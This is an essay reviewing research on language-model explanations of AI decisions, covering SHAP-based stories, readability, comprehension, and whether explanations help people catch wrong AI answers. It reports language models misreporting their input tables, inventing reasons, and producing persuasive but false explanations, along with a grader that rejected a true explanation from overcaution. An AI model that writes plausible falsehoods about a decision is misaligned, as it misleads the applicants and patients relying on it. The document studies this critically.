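People easily misread what a plus sign means, and language models do too. Cedro and Martens also print explanations by several systems for what appears to be the same applicant. Credit amount and age have opposite signs, so in an accurate explanation they can't both count for her or both count against her. Yet both the amount and her youth make her a worse risk in the explanation from a variant of Explingo, a system that Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explingo*. In the XAIstories explanation,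 the large loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability", but in the first story it was the main point against her, so at least one of those two accounts is wrong.

### Would a false story score as well as a true one?

Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic measures of how story-like an explanation is. Several of them depend on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

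perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Low perplexity doesn't make a text a good explanation. Templates had the lowest perplexity in Cedro and Martens's tests because they repeat the same phrases. Their continuous structure rate instead measures how much the perplexity rises when someone shuffles the sentences:

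continuous structure rate = (perplexity of shuffled text − perplexity of ordered text) / perplexity of ordered text

Shuffling should raise a story's perplexity by a larger proportion than a list's, because sentences in a story depend on the ones before them, while items in a list can usually change places. If a story's perplexity rises from 12 to 18 when shuffled, its rate is (18 − 12) / 12 = 0.5. A list that goes from 5 to 6 has a rate of 0.2. In the credit example, the story scored 0.52 and the list 0.40, a fairly small gap for two texts chosen to illustrate the difference.

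The formula doesn't use the SHAP values. If someone swapped "good" and "bad" throughout the credit story, the sentences would depend on one another just as before, so there is no reason to expect a much lower score. Another of the seven measures gives higher scores to explanations with more cause-and-effect phrases, such as "therefore" and "as a result". Tuning a system to score well on it would encourage causal claims whether or not the numbers supported them.

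Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless text to show that older measures are easy to fool. It contains sentences such as "Thus, the model works, and the final decision stands." Their figures for this text can also be used to test one of their own measures, the fluency-diversity rate. This is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct, squared and then divided by the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The meaningless text scores 0.94² / ln(17.37) ≈ 0.31, and the genuine credit story also scores 0.31.

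More generally, low perplexity is not a reliable sign of truth. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a common type of transformer predicts any text accurately and confidently, there must be another text with very low perplexity that the model gets wrong.

In their main benchmark, Cedro and Martens compared seven ways of writing explanations, using 30 cases from each of six datasets. The two versions of XAIstories had the best average ranks across the new measures, and the templates did badly. The results for the continuous structure rate are less clear. On two datasets, a templated list of several sentences scored slightly higher than the original XAIstories (0.15 to 0.13 and 0.24 to 0.22). The only statistically significant differences on this rate involved two methods that write a single sentence. One sentence can't be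 shuffled, so these methods had no score and the researchers ranked them last. With only six datasets, the test could easily have missed real differences between the others. No people read the explanations, so the benchmark can't show whether a higher score helps anyone understand a decision.

### Checking the words against the numbers

A direct check compares the story with the table it was written from. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had a language model read each story and record, for every factor mentioned, its rank in importance, the direction of its effect and its value for that case. A simple program then compared these records with the SHAP table and the input data. Rank, direction and value each have a separate score, which is the share of recorded items that match.

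Four language models wrote stories for 60 cases about football awards, credit and school results. They got 96% to almost 100% of the directions right, compared with about 97% for stories the researchers wrote. The models generally did worse on rank. Three scored between 82% and 91%, and GPT-4o scored at least 90%.

The researchers then gave the models false tables, with every sign reversed and the order of importance inverted. A model that followed its instructions would have reproduced the false signs, and only about 4% of directions should have matched the original table by accident. In fact, between 15% and 31% matched, depending on the model. When a false table showed that scoring goals made a team less likely to win an award, the models often wrote that goals helped.

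They had misreported the table they were given, even though what they said happened to be true of the original. Prediction models sometimes learn strange patterns from poor data, and an explanation is one of the few ways to find out. If the language model replaces a strange pattern with a sensible one, the reader loses the evidence that something is wrong. Perplexity didn't reliably expose the false tables either. On its own, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", but within a story the models gave plausible reasons for implausible claims, and for two of the four models perplexity fell.

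The most recent evidence comes from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026). Five language models explained 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, using the three largest SHAP values for each decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction of a factor's effect 98.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 94.4% of the time, but the two smallest models were right only 71% and 76% of the time. Since each explanation covered three factors, at most about 4% of Claude's explanations contained a reversed direction. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to protect customers' privacy, could mislead a large share of its applicants.

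The errors were systematic. In 86% of them, the language model presented something favourable as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such claims "plausible falsehoods". In data on Saudi employees, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini treated it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that more experience is better. More women than men had this level of experience, so the language model described the most important factor correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Changing the employee's stated group hardly affected accuracy, so hiding it from the language model wouldn't have solved the problem.

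Sometimes none of the three factors supported the decision, and the language model made up a reason. Two models told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". Three models sometimes mentioned a student's health in the explanation, although they had been told that the prediction model hadn't used it. A student would find this very hard to detect, because poor health often does affect schoolwork.

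Each of the five language models mentioned, on average, at least 94% of the three required factors, so they rarely left one out. Most omissions happened by design before the models wrote anything, because they received SHAP values for only three of the credit model's 17 inputs.

Automatic checking can remove many of these errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 stories and had a language model rewrite those that failed a check of rank, direction and value. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the checking and rewriting, the number of stories with errors fell from 30 to 3. But when they added a second reviewer, another copy of the model that suggested ways to make the text flow better, accuracy on rank fell on four of the five datasets.

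Explingo uses GPT-4o both as a "narrator", which writes the explanation, and as a "grader", which scores it. When the narrator received three handwritten examples, its average score for fluency rose from 2.5 to 3.7 out of 4, while its score for accuracy fell from 4.0 to 3.1. Some of that fall came from grading errors. The grader agreed with human judges on 96% of 50 test items, but it also failed an accurate story about a mushroom whose lack of smell, according to the SHAP values, made the model more likely to classify it as poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that the grader was overly cautious because the subject was dangerous. A grader that rejects true explanations because they are surprising could push a narrator towards false ones that sound sensible. The method used by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues is less prone to this problem because the language model only extracts the claims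 and is not given the correct answers.

None of these checks tests whether the SHAP values are correct. A letter to the applicant who lacked both a steady job and a long credit history could pass them all and still mislead her about what to do.

### What readers find convincing

The best-known result in favour of stories comes from XAIstories. Martens and colleagues showed two stories each to 66 members of the public, who found them convincing 93.2% of the time. The researchers describe the stories as "more convincing", but they only asked whether each story gave a convincing interpretation of the prediction, yes or no, and gave participants nothing to compare it with. Participants saw the story and an overview of the inputs but not the SHAP values, so they couldn't tell whether the story matched those values. Data scientists who did see the values found the stories convincing 77.8% of the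 time, and some objected that the stories made unsupported assumptions.

The prompt asked GPT-4 for a "plausible, fluent story", so it is not surprising that readers found the stories plausible. In the paper's example of a loan explanation, the applicant lives in "their own house", although the data list him as a renter.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly how little evidence affects whether an explanation is convincing. People first wrote their own explanations of why a classifier had mislabelled a picture, then compared them with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 had information about which part of the picture had changed the classification, participants found its explanation at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. When it had to guess, the figure was still 66.8%.

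Stories can still help people understand the numbers, whether or not they lead to better decisions. In a test with 68 people, 83.8% picked the best one-sentence summary of a credit assessment after reading a story, compared with 33.8% after seeing a SHAP chart. They were also better at predicting how changes to the inputs would affect the model after reading a story (64.7% versus 48.5%). But the test compared stories with a technical chart, so the benefit may come from the use of sentences rather than the story. A plain list of how each input affected the result, with entries such as "the size of the loan counted against you", might work just as well without adding a sequence that the model never followed.

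## What makes an explanation easy for a nonexpert to understand?

A person who calls an explanation easy to understand may mean that its sentences are easy to read, that its concepts are familiar, or that it led them to the right conclusions. Simple sentences about familiar concepts can still leave a reader with the wrong idea.

### Short words and short sentences

Sentences are the easiest part to measure, because a computer can simply count. Many health researchers use the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which turns sentence length and word length into a US school grade:

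grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A text with a grade of 8 should suit an American eighth-grader, who is about 13. Take the applicant whose short credit history cost her a loan. The bank might write, "We refused your application mainly because your credit history is only eight months long." This is one sentence of 14 words and 24 syllables:

0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × (24 / 14) − 15.59 ≈ 10.1

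Or it might write, "Your file is thin. That is why we said no." These two sentences have 10 words and 10 syllables between them:

0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 ≈ −1.8

Most adults would understand the first letter, though the formula rates it at a tenth-grade level. The second letter uses lenders' jargon, though the formula rates it as easy enough for a child who hasn't started school. A "thin file" is a credit record with few entries, and an applicant who doesn't know this may think she forgot to enclose a document.

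The grade is also unstable for texts this short. One more syllable would raise the first letter's grade by 0.8. Splitting the letter into "We refused your application. The main reason is that your credit history is only eight months long" lowers the grade to 5.8, although the reader needs exactly the same concepts. Some other formulas measure vocabulary more directly. The Dale-Chall score, for example, rises with the share of words that aren't on a list of familiar ones. But it probably wouldn't reflect the difficulty of "thin file" either, because both words are common and only the combination is obscure.

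Readability formulas are still useful for finding texts that are likely to confuse readers. *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Meade and colleagues in which patients better understood health materials that had been rewritten at a lower grade level. It also warns that readability is only a proxy for comprehension.

Yao and colleagues studied how language models explain a diagnosis. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 a set of 156 prompts, each describing a patient's age, sex, region, education and illness, and asked for a short speech in which a doctor delivers the diagnosis. The illnesses were obesity, pancreatic cancer, Alzheimer's disease and chronic heart disease. On five readability formulas, the speeches scored at roughly a grade 9 to 13 reading level, well above the grade 6 to 8 that experts commonly recommend for public health materials.

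That average makes the models look worse than they were, because some of the imaginary patients had medical degrees. Claude's Flesch-Kincaid grade was about 12.1 for them but 6.8 for patients with a high school diploma or less, which is within the recommended range. GPT-4o adapted less, with grades of 11.2 and 8.3 for the same two groups. Several major American health organisations set a stricter limit of grade 6, and neither model met it for the least educated adults and children. Both models had been told how educated the patient was, which a real patient may not mention.

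Reading level matters more for some audiences than averages suggest. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty accessing and understanding information (Ankolekar, 2026), so a patient may not understand an explanation even when it comes from a clinician.

### Concepts the reader already has

An ecology professor struggled with a leaf-classifying system because it used unfamiliar features, a problem that shorter words would not have solved. Reiter concludes that it would help to give priority to messages about features and concepts the reader already knows.

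Using familiar terms can conflict with accuracy. If a program that classifies leaves relied mostly on a measurement that no ecologist uses, an explanation in terms of familiar features would describe a different way of classifying leaves. It is usually better to keep the unfamiliar factor and explain it. A bank can replace "thin file" with "few records of past borrowing" without changing the meaning. But this only works if the factor has a short definition, and some patterns that AI systems pick up don't have one.

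Different readers may also need different facts. Reiter's other example is Babytalk, a family of programs that summarised data from neonatal intensive care. Separate programs used the same data to write summaries for doctors, shift summaries for nurses, and summaries for parents that took their feelings into account. Parents and nurses have different decisions to make and different worries, so simplifying the nurse's summary wouldn't turn it into the parents' one.

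People who build AI systems may misjudge what others want to know. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an AI system's output and act on it in their ordinary work. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this difference is, but it could lead developers to write explanations for people like themselves.

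Language models may struggle to tailor an explanation to a reader's level of education. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 13,392 questions, such as "Why do countries have flags?", and had GPT-4 answer 400 of them at three levels, for adults with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Three people then judged which level each answer suited, without knowing the intended one. The majority view matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Raters thought that most of the answers suited high school. For 40 of the questions, answers that the researchers picked by hand from the web matched 79% of the time.

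The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. The researchers took their elementary answers from an internet forum for simple explanations and their graduate answers from journals and research papers, so raters may have recognised the style of the source. They also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models may well do better. More importantly, the raters were guessing what other people would understand. In a second study, people with each level of education judged whether the answers told them something new and connected with what they already knew. They found GPT-4's answers about 20% less suited to their needs than the hand-picked ones, and the gap was largest for people with high school and graduate educations. This is a more relevant measure, though it still relies on readers' own judgment.

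GPT-4 did change its answers for different levels. Its graduate answers were longer than its elementary ones, averaging 8.5 sentences rather than 4.6, and used more uncommon words. But the readability scores for the three levels overlapped heavily, and Joshi and colleagues found much the same with three other families of models. This could still be consistent with the clear differences that Yao and colleagues found, because averages can differ while individual texts overlap, and the two studies used different models and tasks.

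Education is a crude guide to what someone knows in any case. The ecology professor would have qualified for the graduate version of everything.

### Why this and not that?

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that people want explanations to be contrastive and selective, meaning that they show why one thing happened rather than another and give only one or two of the causes. Miller's evidence came mostly from research on how people explain things to one another, so it doesn't directly show which AI explanations people understand best.

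The comparison a person has in mind can change the right answer. Suppose the refused applicant has a friend with an equally short credit history, who has never missed a payment and gets 13 points for her income instead of 6:

50 − 22 + 13 = 41

The cutoff is 40, so the friend gets her loan. If the applicant, who scored 20, asks why the bank refused her and not her friend, her credit history is no longer part of the answer, because it lowered both their scores by 22 points. The missed payment accounts for 14 points of the 21-point difference between their scores, and income for the other 7. A letter that cites her credit history correctly explains why she fell short of the cutoff, but not why the bank treated her and her friend differently. The bank can't know she is asking about her friend unless she has a way to tell it.

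Contrastive explanations can be brief because they leave out whatever the two cases share. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found them significantly shorter for a type of program that chooses actions by reasoning about beliefs, goals and plans. It is less clear that people understand them better. The paper notes that people may prefer less effective explanations, and cites an experiment on self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. Participants who read contrastive explanations understood the vehicle's behaviour no better than those who read ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

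Preferences also vary with the reader. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article, describes a study using clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins for patients were also significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, perhaps because they wanted to know what would have to change for the diagnosis to be different. But satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding, since the people choosing when to claim a pension were just as satisfied with explanations that contained no information.

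A counterfactual is also of little use if the reader can't change anything, as when a patient's risk comes entirely from her age. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for automated homes and offices, included a scenario in which none of the relevant conditions could change. In that scenario, the causal and counterfactual explanations differed only in their wording.

Selecting one or two causes makes an explanation easier to read, but it also leaves gaps for the reader to fill.

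### Where readers go wrong

In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced an AI tool that predicts whether a newly registered jobseeker will find work within six months, and recommends what support to offer. According to *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), the tool shows caseworkers ten factors that influenced the prediction, such as how long the person has been unemployed and where they live. Anyone can understand the items on the list. But the tool doesn't indicate how each one affected the prediction, and one caseworker complained of not understanding "what tilts the scale" when the answer is no.

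Berman found that people often explain their judgments with an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise unstated. For example, someone who says "She has been out of work for two years, so she is unlikely to find a job soon" leaves the listener to fill in that long unemployment lowers a person's chances. Listeners do this easily, and usually correctly, if they already believe the premise. If the model being explained has learned something surprising, they may fill in the wrong premise, as GPT-4o mini apparently did when it treated an employee's few years of experience as a disadvantage.

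Berman's method generates explanations whose gaps a reader will fill correctly. It works on generalised linear models, a fairly simple type in which each input has a fixed weight. In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. A patient who knows less about spines might fill the same gaps differently.

Some explanations have gaps that readers can't fill from the text, no matter how much they know about the subject. Suppose a lending program gives the most points to people with about four credit accounts and fewer to people with more or less than that. An applicant reads, "The number of accounts you have lowered your score by six points." This is accurate and easy to read, and she knows what an account is, but she can't tell from it whether she has too few accounts or too many. If she concludes that she should open another one, she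 has drawn an out-of-scope conclusion, meaning one that the explanation doesn't support.

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. They showed them three charts about an applicant called Alex, who had scored 31. The first showed feature attributions, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to his score. The second showed a counterfactual, the smallest set of changes that would raise his score to a target. The third showed how his score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed fixed.

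Participants mostly understood what each chart showed, but they rarely noticed when a chart didn't contain the answer to a question. Four of the nine used feature attributions to decide which way an input should change. One reasoned that three inputs had counted against Alex, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important, but the counterfactual showed only the smallest set of changes that would alter the outcome. All nine judged an input's importance from the slope or shape of its curve.

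An explanation leaves out the details of how a program produced it. This is fine until the reader asks a question whose answer depends on those details. The reader then makes up an answer, usually without realising it. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky".

Showing people more information didn't help much. Participants who saw all three charts together had the answer to every question on the screen, but they tended to stick with a favourite chart and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that responded to each question with the appropriate chart didn't reliably correct their misunderstandings either. After reading about feature attributions, one participant still thought that a counterfactual showed which inputs were important, and nobody had explained why it didn't.

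### What a conversation adds

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that deals with the misunderstanding before it answers the question. It works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. This approach follows research on "refutation texts", which correct misconceptions more successfully when they identify the mistaken belief, explain why it is wrong and offer an alternative.

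They tested it online with 316 people, in two parallel experiments. Half saw feature attributions and half saw the curves. In each half, one group got only the chart and a brief note on what it showed. A second group could also question a version of the chatbot that explained when a conclusion was out of scope but never offered another explanation. A third group used the full chatbot. Everyone practised on two applicants, and the chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without any help. Six of the ten could not be answered from the chart, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

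The results for feature attributions were as follows:

| Group | All questions | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 49.3% | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's scope | 61.5% | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Full chatbot | 76.0% | 80.4% | 65.7% |

The pattern for the curves was similar, with overall scores of 40.1%, 49.2% and 72.0%.

The overall figures don't quite match the last two columns. With four answerable questions and six unanswerable ones, those columns give 44.3% for the chart alone and 71.6% for the full chatbot. The gain is about 27 percentage points either way, so the mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion.

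People's scores on the answerable questions rose by about 12 points. They should have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. That possibility is a more serious concern because someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 60%, almost as much as the middle group.

Extra time may explain some of the improvement. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and had to think up questions. The comparison between the two chatbots is more convincing because people spent nearly the same time with each, and the full version still raised the overall score by 14.5 points. People seem to find it easier to accept that a chart can't answer a question after they have seen something that can answer it.

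A bank might not get the same benefit by adding a sentence about scope to its letters. The participants who got only a chart also had a written note on what it communicated, yet they recognised fewer than three in ten of the unanswerable questions. The chatbot told people about a limit just as they were about to cross it, whereas a letter would have to list the limits in advance, and most of them would be irrelevant to any given reader. A letter could at least rule out the most likely mistakes, with a sentence such as "This does not mean that you should open more accounts."

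People evidently have many questions that a single explanation can't answer. Chatbot users asked about 12 questions each, and 77.5% of these went beyond the chart in front of them. A language model classified the questions, so the percentage is approximate. In the human conversations Berman studied, people also said when they didn't have an answer and corrected questions that assumed something false, which a fixed text can't easily do. For example, if an applicant asks why her age counted against her, but the program never used her age, the useful reply is that her age wasn't a factor.

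All of this depends on the chatbot having information about the explanation's limits. Xuan and colleagues gave their chatbot a written description of what each explanation method is for, how it works and where its limits are. Ordinary code computed the explanations, and the language model only interpreted questions and worded the replies. A general-purpose chatbot that justifies its own answer has no such description to use.

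### Feeling sure and being right

Participants in the online experiment also rated how easy the explanations were to understand. The ratings barely differed between groups, and no difference was statistically significant, although the full chatbot had raised scores by more than half. People who got most of the unanswerable questions wrong found their explanation about as easy to understand as did people who got most of them right.

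People who saw feature attributions rated them as less detailed after the limited chatbot told them what was missing, even though they had seen the same charts and now understood them better. A company that designed its explanations to please customers would have a reason to leave such warnings out. The rating recovered with the full chatbot.

How well people feel they understand an explanation can also depend more on its format than its content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting the feature attribution method Occlusion-1 more than SHAP. Once the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. Much of Occlusion-1's apparent advantage therefore probably came from a preference for text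 over charts.

Many claims that an explanation is easy to understand rely on users' ratings. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) had language models explain a program that sorted people by their well-being, and 56 people filled in a standard questionnaire about their experience of using the explanations. The paper concludes that nonexperts can easily interpret the explanations. The questionnaire can show that people found them clear and efficient, but someone who misread every explanation could give the same ratings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* warns that a polished AI explanation can leave its user with "an unearned sense of expertise".

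Ratings and test results sometimes agree. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants gave AI-written explanations of medical notes an average of 4.58 out of 5 for clarity and answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly. These questions only tested whether readers took in the facts. People in the interviews about Alex were also good at that, but they had trouble when they wanted to know something other than the facts they were given.

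Xuan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers include questions in comprehension tests that the explanation can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option. These questions are easy to add. Without them, a reader who correctly reports that the number of accounts lowered her score by six points gets full marks, even if she is planning to open another account.

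## Do written explanations help people tell a right AI answer from a wrong one?

People can understand every sentence of an explanation and still accept a wrong answer. This is a bigger problem for a nonexpert deciding whether to accept an answer than for an engineer debugging a system. The engineer can run the system again with different inputs, while the nonexpert usually has only one answer and one explanation.

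Reiter thinks scrutability, the chance to detect mistakes, is especially important when the user has information that the system lacks. For example, a doctor can see the patient, while a medical program may have only the patient's records. If the program's explanation lists the symptoms it took into account, the doctor may notice that an obvious one is missing. An explanation that only builds trust is helpful if the program is right, but makes the doctor less likely to look for the missing symptom if the program is wrong.

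A good explanation should increase people's willingness to accept right answers more than their willingness to accept wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three sets of tasks, using an AI system about as accurate as the people it was helping. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase that improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

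Some earlier experiments had found that explanations improved decisions, but Bansal and colleagues pointed out that this happened only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. Then anything that makes people follow the AI more often will tend to raise their scores, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

### Why a higher score may not mean better judgment

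A person's accuracy when working with an AI system depends on three quantities:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and *r* (error recovery) is the share of wrong answers that the person corrects.

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) shows why *a* and *r* need separate attention. The researchers gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a made-up AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer had an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

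People who saw only an explanation accepted 78.2% of the right answers and recovered from 17.2% of the wrong ones. With only sources, they accepted 73.4% and recovered from 31.8%. Their overall accuracy was therefore:

explanation: 0.5 × 78.2 + 0.5 × 17.2 = 47.7%

sources: 0.5 × 73.4 + 0.5 × 31.8 = 52.6%

Now suppose that Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way:

explanation: 0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2 = 72.1%

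sources: 0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8 = 69.2%

People who read explanations now have higher overall accuracy, although they still catch only about half as many errors as people who don't. A company that tested the two designs with a fairly reliable system could easily choose the one that protects its customers less when the system fails. Overall accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is rarely true in medicine or lending.

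### Visual puzzles and law questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students in scientific and technical fields, who earned money for each correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved puzzles that showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI system's answer, and after seeing an explanation. For half of the experiment, the explanation was a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other half, it was a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had most affected a different AI system.

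| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but did not raise their confidence. The explanation produced a small but statistically significant increase in confidence, without improving accuracy. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident at the start and 36% of the time if they had been most confident.

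This experiment has some weaknesses as a test of written explanations. The figures combine text with heatmaps, and 27 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Participants had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

The second experiment avoided the last problem by showing everything at once. It split 100 students into five groups, each of which attempted ten hard puzzles. The group that worked without the AI got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. These groups averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences between them were not significant. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so a student who accepted every answer would have scored 60%.

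Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, but the differences in recovery across the four groups were just short of statistical significance (p = .055, against the usual cutoff of .05). The groups also saw different puzzles and different AI systems. Claude wrote the explanations, while a program trained specifically on such puzzles produced the probabilities, and Claude's mistakes may have been harder to catch.

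A list of probabilities also helps a person who doubts the AI's answer find the right one, because it shows which option the AI ranked second. An explanation that defends a single answer doesn't show this. However, the students don't seem to have made full use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the students would have scored 69.5%, rather than 60.5%, if they had taken the AI's answer whenever its probability was more than 10 percentage points above that of the second-ranked option, and otherwise kept their own.

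The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 again answered six out of ten questions correctly. Each group had 20 students.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
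| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Students who received them were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Their lead in accuracy was large and statistically significant, but they still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The result for correcting mistakes is a little less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which suggests that someone copied one of them by mistake.

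These explanations were also unusual because the prompt asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences about each of the four options, including the ones it rejected. Even when ChatGPT chose the wrong answer, its explanation also discussed the right one. Students could compare the options instead of reading a defence of one, which may account for much of the benefit. The paper doesn't say whether the expert's explanations also covered every option.

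### Persuasive explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people in which written explanations did not help participants tell right AI answers from wrong ones. In each of 20 cases, participants read a table of facts about a person and judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They also saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also read an explanation, which GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

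Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more or judge less accurately. Average accuracy barely differed between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation, and persuasive explanations appeared to have a similar but weaker effect. Reliance fell back with the extremely persuasive explanations, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

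If people followed a mostly reliable system more often, why didn't their accuracy improve? In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Suppose that people accept 5 percentage points more of both kinds, and the AI is right 70% of the time. Their accuracy changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points

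The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size, so it doesn't rule out an effect of explanations on accuracy. But any gain probably came from people following the AI more often rather than from better judgment.

Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance, but people took much longer to decide after reading them, and their response times varied widely. The share of people who were more accurate than the AI was 22.5% with persuasive explanations, 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones, 31.2% with neutral ones and 30.0% with none, but these differences were not significant.

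The neutral explanations are more worrying for nonexperts. Readers may recognise an exaggerated sales pitch and discount it, but a calm, reasonable explanation gives them no sign that the prediction is wrong.

### Arguments for and against

If an explanation that supports the answer can mislead people, adding the case against the answer might help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this idea on five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Participants judged whether an AI model, DeepSeek R1, had correctly answered eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve most of the problems themselves. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

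One group saw only the answers. Each other group also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. They say that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

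Their own results don't support this very well. In the table below, the gap is the difference between the first two columns, and a larger gap means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
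| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

One-sided explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers (almost 14 points) than for wrong ones (about 4). Full traces increased acceptance of right answers by a similar amount and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. Summaries increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as did arguments for and against.

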